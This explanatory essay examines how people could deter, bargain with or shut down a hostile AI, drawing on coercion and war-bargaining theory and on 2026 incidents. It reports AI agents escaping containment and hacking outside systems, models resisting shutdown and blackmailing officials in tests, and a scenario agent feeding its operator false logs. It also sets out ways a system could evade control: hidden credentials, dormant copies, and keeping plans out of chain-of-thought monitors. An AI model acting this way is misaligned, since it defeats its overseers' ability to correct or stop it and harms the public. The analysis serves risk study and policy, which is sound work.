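# Deterring or defeating a hostile AI system: shutdown, threats, sacrifice and unpredictability

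## What does it mean to deter or defeat an AI system?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. If such a system worked against people, they could try to defeat it, which means taking away its ability to act, for example by cutting its power, deleting its software, or shutting it out of the networks it uses. They could also try to deter it, which means giving it a reason to hold back while it is still able to act. Strategists developed the theory of both during the Cold War with human governments in mind, and much of it relies on facts about humans that may not hold for software.

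The word "rogue" covers a wide range of AI behaviour. At the mild end, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. In 698 of them, or about four in a thousand, a system departed from its user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert, according to Fortune (2026). This category is much broader than attacks on people. At the other end, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers an AI system spread across the world that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being or the continuity of government.

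The question became practical in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI admitted that a model under test had broken out of its controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Two days later, US lawmakers were preparing a bill to let the government trigger an emergency shutdown of AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026). Anthropic then searched its records and found three incidents since April in which its Claude models had got into outside companies' systems without authorisation. An article from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a US congressman, describes these incidents and the OpenAI case as warning shots.

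### Force and threats

The distinction between defeating an enemy and deterring one comes mostly from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), he separated brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or blocks something directly, and its success depends only on having enough strength. Coercion depends on the other side choosing to give in to avoid a threatened harm. Schelling wrote that force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but a threat needs a target with something to lose. In a passing remark about driving, he said that a driver who gets his way by risking a collision will fail against an unmanned vehicle.

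Coercion also requires the coercing party to know what its adversary values, and the adversary to understand which behaviour will bring harm and which will avert it. The two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed, because then there would be no outcome that both prefer to continued fighting. Diplomats and intelligence officers spend careers studying these matters in foreign governments, and people would start with much less knowledge of an AI system whose goals are unknown.

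Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence aims to keep an adversary from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined in the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, aims to make the adversary do something, or stop something it has already begun. Schelling illustrates the difference with two cars. If I park across your path, I deter you, because I have nothing more to do and you decide whether we collide. If you want to make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash. Compellence therefore needs a deadline, and the threatening side often has to start inflicting harm and continue until the other complies. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), an introduction for military officers, cites a review of five empirical studies by Alexander Downes that found compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

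The difference between deterrence and compellence matters because people may well discover a rogue AI only after it has started acting. If it has already broken into the power grid, it is too late to deter the break-in. People would have to compel it to leave the grid and give back the passwords, which raises difficult questions about how far it must withdraw, by when, and how anyone would check.

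The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence in 1959 and returned to the distinction in a 1961 book. Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening a penalty for it, while deterrence by denial prevents an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Schaub (2009) explains that punishment increases what an adversary would lose by defiance, and denial reduces what it could gain. Threatening to wipe every copy of a system if it attacks a hospital would be deterrence by punishment. Securing hospital networks so that the system cannot get into them would be deterrence by denial.

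Denial is similar to plain defence, and Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, set out to treat deterrence and defence within one framework. In a passage quoted by Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder says that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A well-guarded data centre can do both, because the guards limit the damage from an attack and may prevent one if the attacker can see them. By contrast, if the system ignores a threat of punishment, carrying it out does not undo the harm, though some punishments, such as deletion, would at least prevent more of it.

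Whether a threat works depends on its credibility, the degree to which the threatened party expects the other side to carry it out. For Biddle, a threat is credible if its source is known to be both willing and able to do the harm. Ability depends mostly on equipment, and willingness is harder to show. Schelling points out that nobody doubts a country will fight for its own territory, but it must work hard to convince others that it would fight a nuclear power on behalf of an ally. Yamashita, following Snyder, considers threats of punishment generally less believable than threats of denial, because a state hesitates to use hugely destructive weapons when the other side can reply in kind. By the same reasoning, a company's threat to switch off one of its own servers is much easier to believe than a government's threat to switch off its country's networks.

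Much recent writing on AI and deterrence concerns threats that states make to one another over AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme modelled on nuclear deterrence under which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) identifies rival governments and the private firms that build the systems as the parties such threats might be meant to influence. Under MAIM, sabotage would damage the AI system, but the threat is addressed to the state, so the scheme can succeed or fail whatever goals the system has.

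### Three adversaries

How far the theory carries over to a conflict with the AI system itself depends on which kind of system people face.

The most manageable case is a system on hardware that somebody can identify, typically the data centres of the company that built it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many computers and there is no one plug to pull, so companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the AI agents responsible and shut down the resources they need. The hardware is "known" if the operator has a complete list of it. If people notice in time and the operator cooperates, they can take away nearly everything the system has at once, including its processors, network connection, passwords and permissions, and with them any chance of finishing what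 it started. They have little need of threats, because they can use force without guessing what the system wants.

This changes once the system has copied itself onto machines that its developer does not control, such as rented cloud servers, hacked office computers or hardware in another country. Nobody then has a complete list of the machines it runs on. People can still delete the copies they find, but each deletion removes only some computing capacity and stops whatever that copy was doing. Companies can also cut off some of the system's access by closing accounts and repairing the flaws it came in through. People can also disrupt what all the copies depend on, chiefly electricity and the internet, but every such measure also harms the hospitals, banks and water companies that depend on the same things. Vermeer's paper considers this kind of adversary and weighs a high-altitude nuclear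 explosion to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and the deployment of specialised AI tools. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a similar RAND exercise, in which players took the part of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to recommend a response to the president.

A superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is defined by its ability, whereas the other two categories are defined by location. It might well run in one known building, where nothing physical would stop the operators from cutting the power. But the system would be better than the operators at concealing what it is doing, persuading staff, getting copies out beforehand and choosing when to act, and these abilities would decide whether the operators even try. Nobody has observed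 such a system in a conflict with people, so claims about it rest on argument alone.

What a superintelligence could lose depends mainly on how well it can maintain its hardware, power and supplies without human labour. While it needs people to run power stations and replace failed parts, they can withhold that labour even if they cannot find a single copy of the system. Once it no longer needs them, it can still lose the chance to achieve its goals. But people could threaten that chance only by a means the system had failed to foresee or block, and the system would be better than they are at finding such means.

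Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts catastrophic incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The cases above fit these categories loosely. A system of roughly human ability, copied across thousands of machines, seems to fit the first. A self-sufficient superintelligence probably fits the second, for which Gruetzemacher recommends immediate investment in resilience to limit what an AI could attack. A copied system that keeps gaining money, machines and skill may move from the first category to the second during a conflict, which is a reason to act early even when early action looks disproportionate.

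### How software differs from a human enemy

A modern AI model consists largely of a file of numbers, called its weights, and the programs that run it. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and each copy immediately has all the skills of the original. An army needs years to replace a trained pilot, but an AI system can replace a lost copy as soon as it has an available machine. The copies can also work in parallel. One can probe a bank's defences while another writes emails and a hundred more look for spare servers, and stopping any of them leaves the others running.

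Backups make an AI system even harder to destroy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of advanced AI, raised this point against MAIM in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The paper concludes that a rival's sabotage of a model in training destroys some progress at best, because developers who discover it can go back to the last good version. The argument concerns human developers, but a rogue system that had stored its weights somewhere safe could recover the same way, as long as some program or accomplice remained to start the stored copy. To defeat such a system for good, people would have to find its dormant copies as well as its active ones. Dormant copies are harder to detect because they are only files on a disk and don't use electricity or send network traffic as active copies do.

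For threats, the more important difference is in what the system values. (To value something here means to choose actions that keep or obtain it, and implies no feeling.) Nearly all human beings want to stay alive, and the theory of coercion could take that for granted, but a system with many copies may not value the survival of any particular one. Schelling describes a similar case from the German bombing of London in 1940. The bombs were pure terror to the Londoners under them, but Churchill saw them as a cause of inefficiency because they made people late for work, and a few casualties were not going to coerce him. A harm that is a punishment at one level of decision can be only a loss of capacity at another. Deleting one copy of a widely copied system may likewise be only a minor loss to the system as a whole.

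Some evidence seems to point the other way. Gruetzemacher refers to research in which AI systems resisted shutdown, and Fortune describes tests by Anthropic in which models from several developers blackmailed officials and leaked secrets against explicit instructions. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in actual use of Claude. A system that resists shutdown may fear death, but it may also resist because it has a task it cannot finish once switched off. These explanations can be told apart only when another copy would carry on the work, because a system that cares about the task rather than itself should then readily give up its own copy. Until people know which explanation fits a given system, the safest assumption is that what it can lose is the chance to reach its goals. Denial takes away that chance, and people can use it without knowing what else the system values.

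Copying also makes it unclear who receives a threat. Schelling wrote that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself. An AI system scattered across many copies might understand a threat and still be unable to control itself. A general's surrender counts because the troops obey. If the copies of an AI system act independently, a copy that accepts terms may be unable to make the others keep them, and people would have no good way to tell whether the others were complying.

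Some differences between AI and human adversaries favour the defender. The developer will often still have the original weights, so people could run an isolated copy of the system and see how it responds to a threat before making the threat for real. Intelligence services have never been able to do this with a foreign leader. The test would be imperfect, because the copy might recognise that it is being tested and the real system may have changed since those weights were saved.

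An operator could also make an AI system an offer that no one can make to a human being, which is to switch it off, keep the file, and promise to run it again one day under agreed conditions. Schelling insisted that every threat needs a matching assurance, because an adversary who expects destruction whatever he does has no reason to comply. A demand that an AI system submit to permanent deletion gives it no such assurance. The promise to run it again might be a real concession to a system that values its own continuation. But a system can't act while it is in storage, so if it wanted something done in the world, the offer would have to include some part of that goal.

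## Why would humans and an AI fight instead of reaching a settlement?

War destroys things that both sides want to keep. If they can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on a similar outcome beforehand and avoid the damage. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a simple bargaining model to explain why they might fight anyway. The philosopher Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applied the model to AI systems with broadly human capabilities. He argued that two common causes of failed bargaining, disagreement about who would win and promises that nobody can enforce, would be especially likely in a conflict between such systems and people.

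### The bargaining range

Fearon illustrates the model with two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each person, so any split that leaves both with more than $30 is better for both.

The same reasoning applies when the sides are unequal. Suppose humans and an AI system dispute a stock of resources, such as computing power and electricity, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the AI wins the whole stock with probability p, and otherwise humans win it. Whoever wins, the AI loses a from the fighting and humans lose h, in the same units. On average, the AI gets p − a from war, so it prefers any peaceful share larger than that. Humans get 1 − p − h on average. If the AI's peaceful share is x, humans keep 1 − x, so they prefer peace when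 x is less than p + h. Both sides therefore prefer any AI share between p − a and p + h to war, and this set of settlements is called the bargaining range.

Suppose the AI would win a war with probability p = 0.4, and fighting would make the AI lose a = 0.1 and humans lose h = 0.2 of the total value at stake. The AI can then expect 0.3 from a war, and humans can expect 0.4. Both sides would do better with a settlement that gives the AI a share between 0.3 and 0.6, which is the bargaining range. At a share of 0.45, for example, each side gets 0.15 more than it would by fighting. The width of the range always equals the total loss from war, a + h, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a settlement. A weak side gets a worse deal, but there is still a deal that both sides prefer to war, so, as Baliga and Sjostrom point out, the balance of power cannot explain a war by itself.

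For a system on known hardware, p and h are both close to zero, so the range is narrow and close to zero, and the operator has no reason to offer the system anything. The model is more useful for a system copied across many machines, where p and h are larger.

Fearon assumes that the stakes are divisible and that neither side likes gambling. He finds this plausible for governments, but it may not be true of an AI. Most national leaders would take half a territory for certain over an even chance of all or nothing. An AI whose goal required at least 70% of the resources, however, would have no use for half of them, and might rather fight for everything at poor odds. The two sides could in principle draw lots instead, with the same odds as the war and none of the damage. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have shared out construction contracts by lottery, and Powell (2006), another political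 scientist, finds that even when stakes are indivisible, there are still agreements both sides would prefer to war. But nobody could force the loser of the lottery to honour the result.

### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range, meaning the settlements both sides prefer to fighting, can disappear if the two sides disagree about the AI's chance of winning. Suppose the AI puts that chance at 0.6 and humans put it at 0.1, and fighting would cost the AI 0.1 of what is at stake and humans 0.2. The AI then refuses any share below 0.5, humans refuse to give up more than 0.3, and they fight. With these costs, the range is empty whenever the AI's estimate is more than 0.3 above the humans'.

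Goldstein expects such disagreements partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Developers test their systems on benchmarks, some of them multiple-choice, and there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. AI systems are also opaque. Their strategies emerge from training rather than from instructions engineers write, so a system may behave in a new setting in ways that nobody saw during testing. Humans and an AI have never fought a war that either side could learn from, and much of such a war might take place inside computer networks, too fast for humans to follow.

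These difficulties could leave both sides with the same vague estimate. Goldstein therefore adds that humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. He also expects humans to be overconfident, because many people would not see an AI as something to bargain with and would assume that humans would win.

Two sides that disagree about their chances of winning have a good reason to share what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each side knows things the other doesn't and can get a better deal by misrepresenting them. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese could not correct the Russians by saying that their army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win might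 have ruined the plan.

An AI that had found a way into a power grid's controls would be in a similar position. If it only claimed to have access, people might think it was bluffing, and if it proved its claim, engineers would learn which flaw to repair. People with a hidden way to shut the AI down would have the same reason not to reveal it.

Secrets of this kind seem a better reason to expect war than differences in how the two sides analyse evidence. Under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, parties with the same information reach the same estimate, so if their analyses differ, at least one of them is reasoning imperfectly. Better reasoning would reduce these differences, but an AI system that had worked out its exact odds would still have a reason to hide them.

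### Power shifts and preventive war

Two sides that agree completely about their chances of winning can still fight if one side cannot bind itself to keep a deal later. Goldstein thinks this commitment problem is likely with AI because AI systems keep getting stronger. They tend to improve as developers train them with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI.

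With the same numbers as before, suppose both sides expect the AI's chance of winning to rise from 0.4 now to 0.9 in the next period, perhaps a year from now, and to stay there. From then on, the AI could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period by fighting, so humans can keep at most 0.2. If humans fight now, they get 1 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.4 per period on average. In exchange for peace, the AI can offer them at most everything in the first period and 0.2 in each later period.

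Over n periods, then, war gives humans 0.4n and peace gives them at most 1 + 0.2(n − 1). Both come to 1.6 at four periods, but by ten periods war gives 4.0 and peace at most 2.8. Humans who look more than four periods ahead therefore do better by attacking now.

Both sides would prefer a different deal, in which the AI takes 0.5 in every period. Humans would keep 0.5 instead of the 0.4 they get from war, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of 0.3. But once the AI's chance of winning has reached 0.9, it can get 0.8 by breaking the agreement, and no court or police force could stop it. Humans can foresee this, so they have no reason to accept the AI's promise.

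An attack made for this reason is a preventive war. The humans in the example need not believe that the AI will ever attack them. Fearon says that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. Goldstein's example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. He adds that the rising side may anticipate a preventive attack and strike first. A rising AI could also hide how fast it is improving, which would make disagreement about p more likely.

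The example assumes that a war settles who gets the resources in all later periods and that its cost recurs in each of them, as it might if power stations and networks stayed in ruins. It also counts later periods as heavily as the present one. Fearon's own version has a single cost of war and discounts the future, so that each period is worth δ times as much as the one before. The declining side then attacks if

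δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining side's cost of war. With p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, humans attack whenever δ is greater than 0.5. They would have to be very impatient to choose peace.

Smaller shifts need not lead to war. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.7, it could get 0.6 by fighting, humans could keep 0.4, and a preventive war would gain them nothing. Powell also finds that large, rapid shifts of power may cause bargaining to break down. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability among the most dangerous developments, because rational parties may be able to adjust their terms to gradual change.

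Some settlements would themselves shift power. For example, an AI would become weaker by agreeing to keep an off switch, or stronger if humans let it improve itself. The side that gains power can then demand new terms. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic land such as the Golan Heights, because whoever holds the high ground is better placed to win the next war.

### First strikes and missing limits

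Commitments also fail when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.6 if it struck first, but only 0.2 if humans did. Allowing for the costs of war, the AI would refrain from attacking only if its share of what is at stake were above 0.5, and humans would refrain only if the AI's share were below 0.4. No share meets both conditions, so neither side could trust the other to keep a deal, even though both would prefer some deals to a war in which only one of them can strike first.

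Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been enough to start a war between states, but it may be a more serious problem with AI. A system that runs in a single data centre loses everything if the operators move first, so it has a strong reason to act before they do. Copies elsewhere would reduce that pressure, much as hidden submarines do for a nuclear power.

Goldstein also considers how far a war would spread once it began. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side has reason to hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

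Human enemies often rely on focal points, which are conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to recognise. Examples can include a coastline, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons. Many of these limits work because they protect both sides. But an AI may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return, and its data centres may be in human cities.

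Fearon is sceptical of explanations like this because he thinks two governments whose only problem was coordination could easily solve it by talking. People could presumably talk to an AI too, so missing focal points seem a weaker cause of war than shifts of power. They might still make a war worse after it started, which is mainly what Goldstein uses them to explain.

### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. He also wants developers to build systems that analyse evidence roughly as people do. To prevent power shifts, he proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, including by limiting the use of AI to improve AI.

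Goldstein's ideas for creating focal points are more unusual. Developers could keep military and civilian AI systems clearly separate. People could publish a list that matches each city with a computing cluster the AI would lose if it attacked that city. They could give AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that any fighting would be about its borders. Goldstein also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, on the grounds that democracies almost never go to war with one another.

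The limit on growth deals most directly with preventive war. In the example above, humans lose their reason to attack if they can be sure that the AI's chance of winning will stay at or below 0.7. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack, so an AI might even welcome the limit. But people would have to check that the AI was keeping to the limit, which would be very difficult if it could be running on machines they don't know about.

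Giving AI systems their own territory could make the power shift worse. With their own land, power stations and factories, they would depend less on human labour and would be more likely to win a later war. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems on many different designs so that they find it hard to join forces, but the same difficulty may leave them unable to guarantee that they will all keep the peace.

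### Legal rights and trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems a few legal rights so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict. Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the company finds that the system's goals only partly match its own, it will want to retrain or delete the system, because a better-matched replacement is worth more. The system may foresee this and resist, and the government would probably help the company. The company benefits from the shutdown, while everyone bears the risk of retaliation.

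Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between humans and an AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other for good, or leave the other alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack, although both would be better off if neither did. The exact numbers don't matter as long as their order stays the same. That order is an assumption, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation.

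One argument is that giving AI systems a right not to be switched off would not reliably prevent a fight, because humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as the systems became more capable. A peace treaty would fail too, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side could not sue.

One proposal would give AI systems some of the rights that companies have, such as the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. An AI could then supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts can enforce small deals like this one, and each deal leaves both sides better off. Over time, the trade could become worth more than anything either side could seize. The AI would also have something to lose, so legal penalties might begin to deter it.

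With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, a side that attacks alone gets 2,000 more than it would if both held back, so future trade has to be worth more than 2,000 to each side to remove the temptation to attack. Even then, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade can make peace stable, but only if each side expects the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving everyone the same idea of what to expect.

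Trade would also reduce the incentive for preventive war. If trade gave humans an extra 0.2 per period in the power-shift example, they would have 0.4 per period under peace even after the AI grew stronger. That is as much as they could get by fighting, so they would have no reason to attack early.

An AI would value computing power partly because it could use it to run more copies of itself or improve itself, so a settlement that gives it computing power may make it stronger. Salib and Goldstein respond to the worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power by arguing that this is less likely than it seems, because the incentives for peace are robust. Their argument depends on humans continuing to have something worth buying.

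### Would a superintelligence bargain at all?

One objection to this approach is that a superintelligence would be more like a natural disaster than a rival state. Unlike a hurricane or an asteroid, a superintelligence would choose its actions for their consequences and could respond to an offer, but people might have nothing to offer it. In the bargaining model, the most humans can keep is 1 − p + a, which is their chance of winning (1 − p) plus what the AI would lose by fighting (a). If p is 0.99 and a is 0.01, they can keep at most 0.02. A bargaining range still exists, but humans would keep only what the AI doesn't find worth fighting for.

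Goldstein largely accepts this. He leaves vastly stronger AI systems out of his analysis, comparing them to humans who step on ant-hills, a case where he says strategic models do not apply. Salib and Goldstein also exclude systems that could reliably overpower humanity, because such systems may need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them.

They argue, however, that even a superintelligence might not be in this position, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI is better than any human at both designing drugs and checking warehouse shelves, but earns far more from designing drugs. Computing time it spends checking shelves is time it cannot spend designing drugs, so it may do better to pay a human to check them.

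This is a good reason for an AI to trade with people if the alternative is to ignore them. It is a weaker reason if the AI could take their land, power stations and raw materials, because the AI would compare the value of human work with everything it could gain by force. An AI that can copy itself cheaply may also be able to do both jobs for less than it costs to feed a worker. Trade might therefore restrain a superintelligence that still needs people to keep its hardware running, but would probably do little to restrain a self-sufficient one.

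The objection also affects bargaining with weaker systems. If people expect a human-level AI to become a superintelligence, they expect its chance of winning to rise to almost 1 and their own later share to fall to almost nothing. Over the three periods of the power-shift example, peace would then give them about 1 in total, and war would give them more. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems of intermediate power to be the most important kind in the short and medium term. If that stage were brief, trade would have little time to build up, and people would have the strongest reason to attack just before it ended. A settlement with a human-level system would therefore have to limit the system's growth, and people would need a way to detect a violation and stop it in time.

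## Could a hostile AI simply be switched off?

People can switch off an AI system if they notice in time that it is working against them, know which machines it runs on, and have the cooperation of whoever controls those machines. Two events in the summer of 2026 show how much depends on these conditions. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to disable two of its newest models for users everywhere. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face for three days, and OpenAI took another week to work out that the attackers were its own. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, without a person directing each step.)

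### Six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of stopping an out-of-control AI system as a six-step ladder. The white paper, from a climate and energy laboratory at Brown University, mainly examines whether US authorities could cut a system's electricity.

First, the developer or the company using the system has to notice that something is wrong. This step fails if the system hides what it is doing or if nobody is watching carefully enough. All the later steps depend on detection, because nobody shuts down a system that seems to be behaving well.

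Next, the developer or a cloud provider, meaning a company that rents out computers, can disconnect the system from the network and cancel the credentials (passwords, digital tokens and accounts) that let it into other systems. But the system may hold credentials that no human knows about, and if it can create accounts, it could open a new one before anybody closes the old one. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators, and that some agents in testing may have been able to get around monitoring.

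The developer can also shut down the model itself. This stops every copy the developer runs, but not copies already running on other people's machines.

If the developer cannot stop the system, the operator of the data centre can switch off the whole facility. But the operator may refuse, be impossible to reach, or have lost control of its own equipment. A court order could overcome a refusal, though it would take time.

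The government could then try to force network companies to cut the facility off from the internet. It would have to reach the firms that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the owner of the building. Colgan and colleagues think the legal powers for doing this are ill-suited, untested or both. One missed path may also be enough to keep the system connected. If ten companies each had a 95 percent chance of blocking their path in time, and their failures were independent, the chance of blocking all ten would be about 60 percent.

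The last step is to disconnect the facility from the electricity grid. This is the most costly and least precise step, and it fails if the facility has backup power or if the system can use computers outside the country.

Cutting the power becomes relevant only once every earlier measure has failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to act. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. It might seem very unlikely that everything would fail, because if each of these had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all four would occur together only once in 10,000 cases.

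But the four failures are not independent if the system is an adversary. It could persuade, deceive or threaten the people who would order the shutdown, or break into the computers that would carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues conclude that a hostile system would try to bring about all four at once. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at this.

### The June shutdown and the July attack

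The June case shows how quickly an AI system can be shut down when its developer complies. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The order used export-control law, which governs what Americans may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so the order effectively shut the models down worldwide. The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Mythos later returned in limited form with added safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

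The shutdown under the June order was at the level of the model and required no power cut or raid on a data centre. But the government was worried about what people might do with the models. Neither model had escaped, so Anthropic did not have to search for copies on other people's machines or overcome any attempt to stay online. It only had to stop users from reaching the models, and it evidently kept the weights, since Mythos came back. The order is therefore good evidence that a government can make a cooperative company act, but weak evidence about whether anyone could switch off a system that was trying to avoid it.

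In July, the problem was detection. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, and then moved to contain them.

OpenAI acted a week after the attack ended, so this containment could not have stopped it. The attack was also too large for monitoring to miss easily. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

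OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to Celebitchy's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risk from automated agents*. California's lawsuit also alleges that the company told the state's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is one side's claim in a legal dispute, and California complains that OpenAI has given few details, so it is hard to know how many of these cases were dangerous.

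A shutdown works only if people can detect the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the system has established itself somewhere else. Suppose the system needs three days to do that. If its developer takes nine days from the start of the attack to recognise it as the attacker, as OpenAI did, even an instant shutdown will come six days too late. Colgan and colleagues accept this limit, writing that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

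OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. Axios reports that the company's goal is a fully autonomous shutdown procedure for severe problems, with an AI monitor that checks the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitor could react within seconds at any hour, which a human committee can't do. But it still has to detect the problem, and it might miss an agent that kept its plans out of its written reasoning. If the monitor is too sensitive, it will also shut down harmless agents, and staff may be tempted to make it less sensitive.

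### When the developer cannot stop the system

Cutting the power would be most useful in incidents that the developer cannot handle alone but that fall short of a worldwide catastrophe. Colgan and colleagues focus on these incidents because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a true catastrophe. Their example is a moderately capable system running on identifiable hardware, with no developer able to shut down the software.

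In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, a building where companies rent space or computing capacity. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the original developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can access. Then it starts extracting money from organisations as "consulting fees". Throughout, it gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

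If the firm could not or would not act, the government would have few good options. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They consider a court order the realistic route and cutting off grid power a weak backstop at best. A judge would presumably want evidence of what the agent had done, but in this case the firm's own records would show nothing wrong. The government might have to reconstruct the attack from the victims' records while the agent continued it.

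Officials would also have to find the right building. Training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing power, but running it takes far less, so the places that could run a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. If the system shared a colocation building with other companies' computers, cutting the building's power could shut those down too.

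Cutting grid power to the right data centre might not shut it down. Data centres commonly have batteries that take over as soon as the grid fails, and generators that can run for as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their generators during a heatwave, to free electricity for air conditioning.

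Cutting grid power would thus often leave the machines running until their backup fuel ran out, and fresh deliveries could keep them running longer. The electricity company can prolong a shutdown, but it probably can't bring one about quickly. To stop the machines at once, somebody would also have to enter the site and disable the generators and batteries. That takes either the operator's cooperation, which would make the grid cut unnecessary, or the legal authority to enter by force.

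These findings apply to US law and US facilities. If a system had copies in several countries, their governments would need to act at nearly the same time, and each would face similar problems.

### When nobody knows who is attacking

In the early days of a real attack, officials might not know that an AI system was responsible. RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which players took the role of the US National Security Council, tested how people with government experience might respond to this uncertainty. Smith and colleagues ran it over two months from spring 2025.

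The four runs lasted two hours each and had 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and most of the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months ahead, with technology and politics much as they were when the runs took place.

In the first round, a massive cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players did not know who was behind it. In the second round, a week later in the story, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

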